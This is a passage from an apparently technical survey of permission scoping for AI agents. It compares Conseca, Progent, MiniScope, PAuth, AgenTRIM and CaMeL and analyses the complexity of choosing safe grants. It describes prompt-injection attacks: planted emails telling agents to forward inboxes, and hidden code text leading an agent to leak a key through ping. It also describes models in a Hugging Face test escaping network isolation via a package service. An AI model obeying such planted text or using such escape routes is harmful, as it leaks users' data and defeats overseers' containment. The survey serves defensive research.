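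An agent can cause harm through its text output alone, without permission to take any other action. For example, an agent that summarises bug reports can leave out the most serious one because another report contains instructions to do so. *Progent*, one of the systems described below, limits tool calls, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that this does not address attacks on the agent's text output.

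Narrower permissions can reduce the overlap. If the fault is in one configuration file, permission can be limited to that file, so the agent can no longer delete the test, though it can still sabotage the configuration file.

### From the user's request to a proposed grant

Software that sets permissions for each task proposes them based on the user's request, enforces them, and may revise them as the task goes on. An attacker who can influence the text used to choose permissions can influence which ones the agent gets. If the software chose permissions after reading the same emails as the agent, an attacker could gain more of them by asking in an email.

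*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that uses a separate model to write a policy for each task. That model receives the user's request and any context the developer has chosen to trust, such as email addresses and file names, but not the contents of emails or files. In one example, a user named Alice asks the agent to respond to urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send mail only from Alice, only to addresses at her workplace, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting any email. Each rule includes a written reason so that a person can check it.

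The separation can make the policy less accurate. If Alice asks the agent to carry out the tasks in her manager's email, the policy model can't determine which permissions the tasks need, because it has no access to the email. Treating more of the context as trusted would make the policy more accurate but also easier to attack.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the policy model with a calculation. It builds on OAuth, a standard that lets users give an app limited access to an account without revealing their password. OAuth divides access into scopes, named bundles of operations such as reading mail or managing a calendar. The agent submits its plan, and MiniScope solves an optimisation problem to find the smallest set of scopes that allows every call in the plan. It then asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have.

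MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes for the agent's plan, but a different plan might do the same task with fewer permissions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an assistant that has to write a report from approved records. It could process them locally, or it could fetch a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, but the first would do the job while disclosing less data. A hijacked agent could also submit a plan that includes the attacker's steps. MiniScope would find the smallest set of scopes for that plan too, and only the user's refusal would stop the plan.

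A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions that is enough to complete it. One plan may need access to sensitive local files, and another may need to send less sensitive data to an outside company. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so somebody has to decide which is worse. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope makes this choice with a cost model but doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique.

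A scope also doesn't restrict the values in a call. If a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, OAuth can check only whether the agent may make transfers. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that finer scopes can't solve this, because there are too many combinations of amount and recipient, and some values aren't known until the task is under way. Their system, PAuth, authorises specific calls instead. The user signs the text of the task, and each server involved uses its own language model to translate that text into a small program. Ordinary software then works out from the program which call the server should receive.

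Suppose the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000. Citi gives the agent a digitally signed balance of $1,200, which the agent passes on to Chase. Chase checks the signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000, and calculates a payment of $300. If the agent asks to pay $301, or to pay someone other than Citi, Chase asks the user first. The agent can't forge the balance because it doesn't have Citi's signing key.

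This works when the request determines the values. PAuth can't predict text that a model has to compose, so the user has to approve any such value. A correction to a failing build is one example, so the overlap case would again need a human reviewer.

### Enforcing and revising the grant

Once a policy exists, conventional software can check calls against it without consulting a model. But some of the policy's limits can be lost when other software turns it into credentials. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a policy that lets an agent send one summary to Alice. If the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail but doesn't restrict the recipient, the mail server will accept a message to Bob, even though the policy and the server's check are both correct.

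A policy may also need to change partway through a conversation. In Christodorescu and colleagues' example, the user asks the agent to summarise issue 745 after the comment on it. The system could clear the agent's conversation and derive a new policy, which is safe but discards what the agent has learned. If it keeps the conversation, it has to revise the policy while the conversation contains a stranger's text.

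Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, handle revision by treating wider and narrower policies differently. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The policy changes as follows:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. A model proposes adding tools to read mail, look up the Slack account and post a message. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
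3. The agent learns the user's Slack name. The model proposes that messages may go only to that name, which narrows the policy, so the change takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. If this fools the model into proposing permission to send email, the proposal again needs approval, and the approver can refuse.

A solver, a program that settles logical questions by calculation, checks whether a change would allow any new call, so an attacker who fools the model can't widen the policy silently. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* reports that hostile text in a tool's result could lead an earlier version of Progent to relax the policy. The remaining weakness is that steps 2 and 4 look alike to the approver, because in both an email has led the agent to ask for more access.

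AgenTRIM, Betser and colleagues' system, chooses which tools an agent can use at each step. Before deployment, it inventories the agent's tools and labels each one low-risk or high-risk. By default, a tool is high-risk if it makes a lasting change outside the agent. If the agent proposes only low-risk calls, it gets all the low-risk tools. If it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets only the tools needed for those calls, and a second model has to approve each call. If it proposes both kinds, the high-risk calls have to wait. On a high-risk step, a hijacked agent can therefore get a high-risk tool by proposing to call it, so the protection depends on the second model.

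Permissions should also end after use. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from maintaining least privilege throughout a task. An agent may be right to read a database in its first step, but it has no reason to keep that access for the next 20. PAuth leaves no permissions in place when the task ends.

### The five systems compared

| System | What it reads | What it produces | What it relies on |
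|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | The user's request, trusted context and tool documentation | Rules for each tool and its values, with reasons | A policy model that understands the request, and a safe choice of trusted context |
| Progent | The request, then the result of each call | Rules for tools and values, revised during the task | An approver who refuses harmful expansions |
| MiniScope | The agent's plan and each service's OAuth scopes | The smallest set of scopes for that plan | A user who notices unnecessary scopes, and tools that work as described |
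| PAuth | The signed request and descriptions of the tools | The exact calls that each server should expect | A clear request, correct translation, and servers that report their own data truthfully |
| AgenTRIM | The agent's proposed calls and a summary of its progress | A set of tools for each step, and a verdict on each high-risk call | Correct risk labels, and a judging model that resists manipulation |

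Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca against fixed policies on 20 file and email tasks, a small real version of the GitHub comparison. On average, their agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes, 12.2 under one that forbade only deletion, and 12.0 under Conseca. The researchers also planted an email asking its readers to forward messages about security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to do what urgent emails asked. So the agent completed about as many tasks under Conseca as under the looser fixed policy, and Conseca blocked forwarding that the looser policy allowed, though the test used one planted email and a model from 2024.

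On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On AgentDojo, 6% of the policy updates needed approval. AgenTRIM had a lower attack success rate on AgentDojo than the defences that come with that benchmark. Betser and colleagues also report that AgenTRIM preserved more useful work than four leading rivals, including Progent, but they took the rivals' results from those systems' own papers, so that comparison is rough.

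Zhu, Tseng and colleagues mainly tested whether the permissions MiniScope granted were minimal. When they asked language models to choose the permissions instead, proprietary models reached 70–83% of the optimum and open-weight models 20–34%. In their simulation of three months of Gmail use, the rate of confirmation requests ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the kind of user. They acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't prevent an attacker from misleading the agent into making extra calls within a scope it already has.

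PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in its test and blocked all 634 harmful calls, which changed values, swapped tools or skipped conditions. Sharma and colleagues count a call as blocked when the server prompts the user about it. They also assume that requests are unambiguous, and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. That assumption is fair for a request to pay Bob $100, but many requests to agents are less specific, such as "fix the build".

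*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests credentials limited to one task, but researchers wrote the limits for each task by hand, much as Alhindi took them from reference solutions. Good results from enforcing such limits therefore don't show that software can choose them. How often software would choose correctly from the request alone is a harder question.

### The September 2026 evaluation

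Noyan (2026) measured this directly in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, using 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task has a label listing which of 15 permissions it needs. Independent experts who relabelled tasks agreed almost perfectly with the original labels.

The system grants a permission only if all three layers allow it. The first is a fixed limit for each department, which includes every permission its staff might need. The second is a classifier that reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task requires. The third is a set of rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending requests to outside websites, with exceptions for departments whose work requires both.

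The classifier is RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks in about 14 minutes and tested it on the other 100. To measure the benefit, Noyan weighted each permission from one to three by risk and calculated how much of the total weight each layer removed. The middle column below shows coverage, calculated from the reported errors.

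| Grant | Tasks with every permission they need | Risk-weighted permissions removed |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 100 of 100 | 0% |
| Department ceiling | 98 of 100 | 27.9% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 77 of 100 | 84.4% |

Setting grants by task removed three times as much as setting them by department. The combination rules had no further effect because the classifier had already separated the dangerous pairs.

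The 84.4% counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. A better comparison is with a perfect grant, which would include exactly the permissions the task needed. The permissions the classifier granted correctly made up about 14% of the total weight, so a perfect grant could have removed at most about 86%. The system came close to that figure, but partly by withholding permissions it should have granted.

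At one setting, the small classifier granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23% of tasks and withheld at least one necessary permission in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model that was given six examples, granted too much in 42% of tasks and too little in 11%. When the small classifier was required to be more confident before granting a permission, it granted fewer unnecessary ones, but the share of tasks missing a necessary permission rose to 27%.

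Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and, on average across permissions, at least 90% of each permission's grants had to be necessary. No setting of either model met both.

A single permission, to read databases, accounted for 34% of the excess when weighted by risk. Noyan concludes that this permission is too coarse because it covers both harmless and sensitive data, and that dividing it would help more than a better classifier. The missing permissions were spread across 12 types, so no comparable fix exists for them.

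Noyan also tested what would happen if an attacker bypassed the classifier, leaving only the ceiling and the combination rules. In three departments, the rules then removed 11.5–13.6% of the risk-weighted permissions and blocked 6–31% of legitimate tasks. In the data department, 28 of 90 tasks failed because they needed to contact a website and the ceiling also let the agent read uploaded files, which none of the 28 tasks needed to do. Applying such rules to a broad fixed grant causes this problem because the agent holds combinations of permissions that it has no reason to use. Noyan suggests checking the combination when the agent tries to use both permissions, but hasn't tested this.

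### Whether a withheld credential is safe from any agent

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* introduced Noyan's broader claim that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however well it reasons or evades controls. If this is right, the protection should last as agents become more capable.

The claim is nearly true by definition for the credential itself, because an agent can't steal a password from an environment that never contained it. But the agent may still be able to cause the same harm another way. It may find a second credential, persuade another agent to act for it, or exploit a flaw in the software that withholds the credential, as the models in the Hugging Face incident did with their test environment. A more capable agent is better at all of these. The claim also doesn't cover credentials that the agent receives for its task or that the classifier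 grants by mistake.

An attacker could cause such mistakes by tampering with the task description that the classifier reads. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will then grant too much. All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the results don't show how often tampering would work. Noyan also argues that the classifier needn't improve as agents do. That depends on whether deriving a policy requires planning.

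### What an evaluation should count

A policy that refuses every call stops every attack, but it also stops the agent from doing its work. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's test, the fixed policy that forbade all changes had a perfect security record, and the agent completed no tasks. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) therefore want tests of least privilege to report false denials, delays and the burden on users, as well as the attacks stopped.

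False denials affect security too, because someone usually has to fix them and may grant too much access in doing so. At Noyan's error rate, a company that ran 1,000 tasks a day would have about 230 with a missing permission. If its staff responded by adding permissions generously, the agents would end up with far more access than the 84.4% suggests, because that figure covers only the grants that the system proposed.

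The burden on users also determines how much protection "blocking" an attack provides. Each of the 634 calls that PAuth blocked would have produced a question for the user, and if people answered as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did, most of the harmful calls would have gone ahead. People might well do better with PAuth's questions, which are clearer than a shell command and should be rarer, but only a test with real users could show whether they do.

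Counting successful attacks can also miss dangerous permissions, because it covers only the attacks that somebody tried, and an agent may hold such a permission through a whole test without using it. Zhou and Zhang recommend measuring unused permissions directly, and Parkinson and colleagues mention a benchmark, Ajar, that measures the privilege a defence leaves open.

Zhou and Zhang also warn against judging every grant by one reference plan. If the build's fault is in a shared library, one agent might correct the library and another might add a workaround in the first repository. A benchmark based on the first plan would count the second agent's narrower grant as an error. They propose stating in advance which effects each task permits and accepting any plan that stays within them.

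## Does choosing the right limit require the agent's own planning ability?

Noyan claims that a permission classifier needn't improve as agents do. One objection is that deciding which permissions an agent needs for a task, and what harm it could do with them, requires working out how the task might go. If that takes as much ability as doing the task, either the limits will fall behind the agents or a system as capable as the agents will have to set them.

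The objection combines three claims. "Policy-writer" here means the person, program or other model that chooses the grant.

- The complexity claim is that choosing a limit is computationally as hard as planning. *Policy analysis for Administrative Role-Based Access Control* (2011) linked the analysis of access policies to AI planning long before today's agents existed.
- The knowledge claim is that choosing a limit in practice takes the agent's knowledge of how tasks get done. Zhou and Zhang come close to this when they argue that least privilege begins with the choice of plan.
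- The regress claim is that a policy-writer with enough ability for the job is itself an opaque component, and so needs limiting too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, raises this problem about language models that write security policies.

One of these claims can be true while another is false, and they call for different remedies.

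### Adequate grants and safe grants

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) uses a simple model of planning that can also describe limits. The world is a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, and if they hold, it makes some facts true and may make others false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to a goal.

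Let G be the agent's grant, and suppose that each action requires one permission. Then:

- G is adequate if at least one sequence of permitted actions reaches the goal.
- G is safe if no sequence of permitted actions reaches a harmful state.

Suppose the GitHub assistant has to fix the build of a public project and then post a public comment saying the build works. It can find the fault by reading either the build log or the code of a private library. It has five possible actions but only four permissions, because a monitor can't reliably distinguish a harmless comment from one that contains private code, so one permission covers both.

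| Action | Permission | Precondition | Facts it makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the build log | Log | None | Fault known |
| Read the private library | Library | None | Fault known; private code read |
| Push a fix | Push | Fault known | Build fixed |
| Post a report | Comment | Build fixed | Report posted |
| Post the private code | Comment | Private code read | Private code public |

The goal is a fixed build and a posted report, and the harm is that the private code becomes public.

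The four permissions (log, library, push and comment) allow 16 different grants. Three are adequate, because the agent needs push, comment and at least one of log and library. Twelve are safe, because a leak requires both library and comment. Only the grant of log, push and comment is both adequate and safe.

The grant of library, push and comment is irreducible, meaning the agent couldn't do the task if it lost any of the three. Someone checking for unnecessary permissions would find nothing to remove. But the grant also lets the agent publish the private code. To prevent this, the policy-writer would have to notice that the log offers another way to find the fault.

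### The general case

Checking whether a grant is adequate is an ordinary planning problem in which the agent can use only the permitted actions. Checking whether the grant is safe is also a planning problem, with the harmful state as the goal, and the grant is safe if no plan reaches that state.

Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, however long the computation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, because a polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for every problem in the class. Computer scientists generally believe that no such method exists.

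Planning can be difficult partly because a plan may have to undo and repeat its own work. For example, three facts can act as the digits of a binary number, with 1 for true and 0 for false. An action can turn a digit on only when every digit to its right is on, and it then turns those digits off. Getting from 000 to 111 takes seven steps, because the agent has to count through every number in between. With 40 facts, it takes about 1.1 trillion steps.

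A computer can check such a problem without storing the whole plan. To find out whether one state leads to another within a given number of steps, it tries every halfway state and checks the two halves one after the other, reusing the same memory. This saves memory but can take extremely long.

The general planning problem is hard even when each action is simple. Bylander showed that a planning problem can imitate any computer program with limited memory, even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Bylander left open exactly how hard the problem is when each action has one precondition and one effect. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) returns to this case.

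### When actions only add facts

The GitHub example is much easier than the general case because its actions never make a fact false or require one to be absent. Software can start with the initial facts and keep applying every permitted action until nothing new becomes true. The result contains every fact the agent could make true. The grant is adequate if the result includes the whole goal, and safe if it doesn't include the harm. With n facts, at most n rounds can add anything new, so the check is fast even for long lists of actions.

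The same check can find an irreducible grant. The procedure starts with all the permissions, removes each in turn, and restores it only if the task has become impossible. One pass is enough, because a permission found necessary earlier in the pass remains necessary after others are removed.

The result depends on which permission the software tries removing first, though. If it starts with the log permission, the task is still possible through the library, so the software ends up with the unsafe grant. If it starts with the library, it ends up with the safe one.

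Finding the smallest adequate grant is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in polynomial time. This follows from Bylander's result that finding the shortest plan is hard even when each action has one precondition and adds one fact. In this setting, a shortest plan never repeats an action, because the second use would add nothing. So if each action has its own permission, the smallest adequate grant contains as many permissions as the shortest plan has actions.

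A policy-writer may not need the smallest grant, since counting permissions gives reading a log the same weight as deleting a repository. But finding a grant that is both adequate and safe can also be NP-hard. Suppose the permissions come in pairs, and granting both permissions in a pair is dangerous, so the grant can include only one from each. Suppose also that each part of the task needs at least one of three permissions. With 40 pairs, there are about a trillion ways to choose one from each. Finding a choice that covers every part of the task is another form of 3SAT, a standard logic problem. Bylander uses 3SAT in a similar proof. Checking a proposed grant is still fast.

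### Access rights that can spread

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied a related question about access control in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They wanted users to be able to tell, before giving away a right, whether it could spread to someone unauthorised.

Their model is a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or other object, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands change the table if certain rights are present. One command, for example, lets a file's owner give a friend the right to read it. Other commands can create new users and objects. A system is safe for a particular right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that didn't have it.

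Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. The table can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, with each new row extending the machine's memory. The right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can predict for every machine. If no command can create anything, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, like planning with a fixed list of facts.

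The take-grant model was a response to this result. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes it as a network of users, programs and files connected by rights. Only four rules can change the network:

- Take: if A has the "take" right over B, A can copy to itself any right that B holds.
- Grant: if A has the "grant" right over B, A can give B any right that A holds.
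- Create: A can create something new and receive rights over it.
- Remove: A can give up its own rights over something.

If agent A has the take right over agent B, and B can read a private repository, then A can obtain the right to read it too. In general, software can find who could acquire a right by looking for certain kinds of path through the network. According to Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, the time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the network, even if the agents can create any number of new objects.

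The safety question is easier to answer under the take-grant rules because they ban arbitrary commands. In the 1976 model, Bishop notes, the question remains undecidable even if nobody can delete anything, because designers can still combine commands with several conditions into a working computer. The take-grant rules are too restricted for that. So engineers can make the safety question much easier to answer by choosing a simpler permission system.

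The basic test assumes that everyone cooperates to spread the right, a sensible precaution when an attacker might hijack any agent. Snyder also shows how to calculate the smallest number of participants who would have to act, which gives a rough idea of how many agents in a team an attacker would have to control. Bishop extends the model to information that spreads without any transfer of rights, as when Alice sends Bob copies of a file he can't open.

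The take-grant model can't show whether an invoice is false or a code change contains a back door, so its speed helps with only some of the harms an agent can cause. Richer permission systems can also be hard to analyse. Many companies assign permissions to roles, such as accountant, and let administrators change who holds each role. Jha, Li and colleagues found in *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies* that questions about such systems are PSPACE-complete in general and remain so under several restrictions.

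### Hard problems are hard for the agent too

The complexity claim is correct for the general case, but it describes how hard the problem is for any solver, so it doesn't show that a policy-writer must plan as well as the agent. If finding a plan takes a trillion steps of search, the agent probably can't find it either. If the agent finds one in a few minutes, the policy-writer could have found it with the same method.

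To prevent harm, the policy-writer has to rule out every harmful plan, because the agent needs only one to cause it. The agent may find that plan by luck or receive it from an attacker.

Hard cases may also be rare. Bylander cites earlier work showing that most planning problems can be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about how they arise. This is more reassuring about adequacy than about safety, because users' tasks are not usually designed to be difficult, but an attacker can look for an unusual arrangement of permissions that the defender's software handles badly.

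A policy-writer can also refuse any grant that it can't show to be safe. One quick way to check safety is to assume that facts never become false and ignore any requirement that a fact be absent. The agent can do at least as much in this simplified model as in the original, so if the simplified model contains no route to the harm, neither does the original. Some tools that map attacks on computer networks similarly assume that an attacker never loses access once gained.

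This method produces false alarms. Suppose the GitHub assistant has all four permissions, but reading the private library removes its permission to comment. The assistant can still do the task by reading the log, and it can't leak the code. The simplified check ignores the lost permission, so it wrongly rejects the grant. Here the policy-writer can leave out the library, and the assistant can still do its task. But if the task were to post a comment and then read the library, leaving out the library would block legitimate work.

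If such refusals are frequent, users may also loosen the limit themselves, as many users of Claude Code have.

### Knowing one way to do the task

The coverage formula treated the permissions a task needs, N(t), as a fixed set. Zhou and Zhang instead make them depend on the plan. Let Π be the set of plans that achieve the goal to an acceptable standard, and let A(π) be the permissions that plan π requires. The agent can do the task within grant G if there is

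a plan π in Π such that A(π) ⊆ G.

This makes adequacy somewhat easier to establish than the knowledge claim implies. The policy-writer has to know one acceptable way to do the task, but doesn't have to predict which way the agent will choose. A more able agent may find a plan that fits within a narrower grant. But if the agent can do a task that the policy-writer doesn't know how to do, the policy-writer has to guess which permissions the task needs.

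For routine tasks, experience can partly replace planning ability. Noyan's small trained classifier granted unnecessary permissions less often than the much larger Claude Haiku 4.5, though it also withheld necessary ones more often. In the MiniScope tests, proprietary models came much closer to the optimal permissions than open-weight ones, which suggests that general ability mattered more there.

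Neither comparison tests the knowledge claim directly, because neither varied the agent. A better experiment would pair the same policy-writer with increasingly able agents. For each agent, it would measure how many tasks the policy blocked that the agent could otherwise have done, and how many harmful outcomes the agent could still cause. If the policy-writer needs to match the agent's ability, both numbers should rise as the gap in ability grows.

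Sometimes even the most capable policy-writer lacks the information needed to choose the right limit. The policy-writer can't tell from the request "fix the build" which of the user's other 49 repositories contains the fault. Zhou and Zhang suggest first granting limited access for exploration, because choosing a plan may require less access than carrying it out. The GitHub assistant could start with permission to read the log and then request write access to one repository. But whoever uses the assistant's findings to decide what further access to grant may have to read text that an attacker could have written.

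### Translating the request into a policy

The policy-writer also has to know what the user means. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a formal policy is correct if it agrees with the user's written instructions on every operation, in every situation the system could reach. Software can't check this directly, because the instructions may be ambiguous. Another model could judge whether the policy matches the instructions, but its judgement would also be probabilistic.

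This approach leaves three problems open. The system needs definitions for words the user leaves vague, such as "sensitive" in "do not share sensitive data". It needs a reliable way to compare the policy with the instructions, perhaps by restricting the language people write them in. It also needs a bound on how far the policy can differ from the user's request, including when that request changes during the task.

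Better planning solves little of this. A model might find the best route to a goal and still be wrong about whether the user considers a customer's job title sensitive. The user may not have thought about it either, in which case even a very capable policy-writer needs to ask the user.

### Knowing what each action can do

The case that choosing limits requires knowledge is stronger for safety, which requires a different kind of knowledge. Claude Code used to let the agent run `ping`, a command that tests whether another computer responds, without asking the user. `ping` first looks up the computer's name, and that lookup can carry information to whoever controls the name. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack that used hidden text in a code file to instruct the agent to read a secret key and put it in the name.

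The harmful plan had only two steps, reading the key and running `ping`. Anyone who had listed the lookup among the command's effects could have found the plan with a very simple search. Whoever approved the command seems to have overlooked that effect.

The Hugging Face incident involved a similar gap. The test environment blocked direct connections to the internet but let the models fetch software through a shared package service. That service could make requests to other addresses on the models' behalf, so the models could reach the internet through it. It also let supposedly isolated runs communicate with one another. The models' ability mattered, because they found and exploited weaknesses, but the engineers' list of what the service could do was also incomplete.

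According to Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, the main difference between current agents and older planning software is how much they are told about their actions in advance. Engineers gave the older software a complete description of the available actions and their effects, and the hard part was searching for a plan. A current agent has to work out much of this as it acts, including what a tool will do and whether the result can be undone.

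The formal model therefore leaves out much of the problem. If the policy-writer has a complete list of effects, ordinary software can combine them and may find routes that no person would notice. If the list is incomplete, the software can calculate correctly and still approve a dangerous permission. Faster search can't remove the advantage of an agent that knows more about its tools than the policy-writer does. People who know the tools well can reduce this advantage even if they can't do the agent's tasks, but they have to update their knowledge as the tools change.

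### Checking a plan and ruling out all harmful ones

Checking a plan is usually much easier than finding one. Suppose the agent proposes to read the log, push a fix and post a report. The policy-writer can check in order that the grant permits each action and that the action's preconditions hold, and then check that the goal is true at the end. If every check passes, the grant is adequate, at least in the model. The policy-writer doesn't need to trust the agent, because a plan that doesn't work will fail the check.

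A plan proves nothing about whether a grant is safe. Once the agent has the grant, it can abandon the plan and do anything else the grant permits, so a proof of safety has to cover everything the grant permits.

One way to cover them is to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no permitted action can make false. Return to the version of the GitHub example in which reading the private library removes the permission to comment. A suitable invariant is that the private code isn't public and the agent never has both the private code and permission to comment. The policy-writer can check the five actions one at a time:

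1. Reading the log doesn't affect the private code or the comment permission.
2. Reading the library gives the agent the private code but removes its permission to comment.
3. Pushing a fix changes neither, if the list of effects is complete.
4. Posting a report changes neither.
5. Posting the private code requires both the code and permission to comment, which the invariant rules out.

These five checks cover every plan, even one with a million steps, and the policy-writer doesn't have to predict which plan the agent will choose. The rule works like Schneider's monitor, which blocks a program from sending after it has read a file.

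Someone still has to find the invariant, and a short one may not exist. Harrison and colleagues studied systems where each command makes only one change. They noted that a fairly short list of commands that leak the right is enough to prove such a system unsafe, though the list may be hard to find. They thought that probably no method could guarantee an equally short proof that a system is safe. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found that part of the original argument relied on a faulty assumption and set out a correction.

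For real tools, Zhou and Zhang give conditions under which software can check that an implementation stays within its policy. Both the policy and the descriptions of the tools' effects must use a language simple enough for an algorithm to decide every question. If the software can't determine exactly which resources a call could affect, it must include every resource the call might affect. The agent must also be unable to bypass the monitor. Christodorescu and colleagues similarly want policy languages that let software determine how a new rule would change an agent's overall access.

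If a check misses a harmful plan, the policy-writer can repair the policy without starting again. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that narrowing the permitted actions keeps every earlier exclusion in place, as long as the rules keep the same meaning. Removing a permission the plan needs therefore blocks it without reopening any plan that was already blocked. But the repair may make some tasks impossible, and it comes too late if an attacker discovers the plan first.

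### Limiting the policy-writer

If a language model writes the policy, the system's security depends on that model, so the model becomes part of the trusted computing base. A conventional monitor may enforce the policy perfectly, but nobody can prove the model will always write a suitable one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that there is no precise specification to prove the model correct against, because the correct policy depends on the request and what happens during the task.

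The policy-writer needs few permissions of its own, since it can receive a request and return a policy without any tools. It therefore doesn't necessarily need another model to supervise it, and so on without end. But its authority is much larger than its own permissions, because the agent can do whatever the policy allows.

A fixed outer limit can reduce that authority. The GitHub assistant's policy-writer might choose which repositories the agent can read and change, while a separate rule forbids deleting a repository under any policy. A mistake by the policy-writer then can't lead to a deletion through those permissions. But the policy-writer is still trusted with everything inside the outer limit, so if that limit includes write access to all 50 repositories, a bad policy could expose them all to sabotage.

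Keeping untrusted text away from the policy-writer, as Conseca does, also helps, but the policy-writer can still make mistakes without being attacked. This separation also doesn't help when the attack is in the user's own request, such as the prompt an Anthropic employee pasted in that stole login credentials.

Using one model to write the policy and another to carry out the task provides less protection if the same text can mislead both. Suppose the policy-writer wrongly grants a dangerous permission in 5% of tasks, and the agent would misuse that permission in 1%. If the two failures are unrelated, harm follows in 0.05% of tasks. If the requests that cause misuse also cause the wrong grant, the rate could reach 1%, the same as with no policy-writer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites attacks that got past both a model and its guard, even though the attackers had prepared the text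 for each separately.

A supervising model doesn't always have to be as capable as the agent. According to Anthropic, a small, fast model, rather than the one doing the reasoning, can inspect the results of tool calls before they reach the agent. But checking a web page for hidden instructions is a narrower job than deciding which permissions a task needs, so this is only weak evidence that a less capable model could write the policy.

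The regress is easiest to stop when conventional software can check the policy against a written requirement, such as "private code must never reach a public page". The policy-writer can then be as opaque as the agent, because the software will reject any policy that fails the check. Deciding whether the requirement is right still takes judgement. For example, this requirement would block a user who wants to publish one file from a private repository, and someone with the authority to make an exception would have to decide whether to allow it.

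## Ways to set limits without matching the agent's planning

Ruling out every harmful plan in advance requires a complete list of what each tool can do, and sometimes a lot of search. Some designs avoid this by changing how the agent works. In the best-studied one, the agent must commit to a plan before it reads anything an attacker could have written.

### Fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses one model to plan and another to read. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes of a client meeting and email them to the client, whose address is in the notes. Going by the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), the system would handle this task as follows:

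1. The planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which finds the notes, extracts the address and sends the email.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the notes in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. To get the address, the interpreter gives the notes to the reading model, which has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
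4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. (CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, a different sense from the usual one.)
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's whole inbox, it may influence the reading model, but that model can only return a value. The program has no forwarding step, and nothing in the notes can add one. The tags deal with a different attack, in which someone has replaced the client's address in the notes with their own. The program then runs as written but with the wrong recipient, and a policy can block it from sending private notes to anyone who isn't one of their permitted readers.

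Here the agent's own plan limits its steps, and the agent writes that plan before an attacker's text can reach it, so no separate policy-writer has to predict the steps. Somebody still has to write the policies in step 5. The tool descriptions also need work, because the program has to parse each tool's output and the planner never sees an example. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) therefore added the exact output format to every description, which they consider a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

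### What a fixed plan costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo as nearly complete protection with "comparable task performance". *Trident* (2026), which presents a rival system, later tested CaMeL with the policies that CaMeL's designers had written for AgentDojo. No attack succeeded, but with no attack present, the share of tasks completed fell from 82.5% to 42.3% with GPT-4.1, and from 86.6% to 46.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

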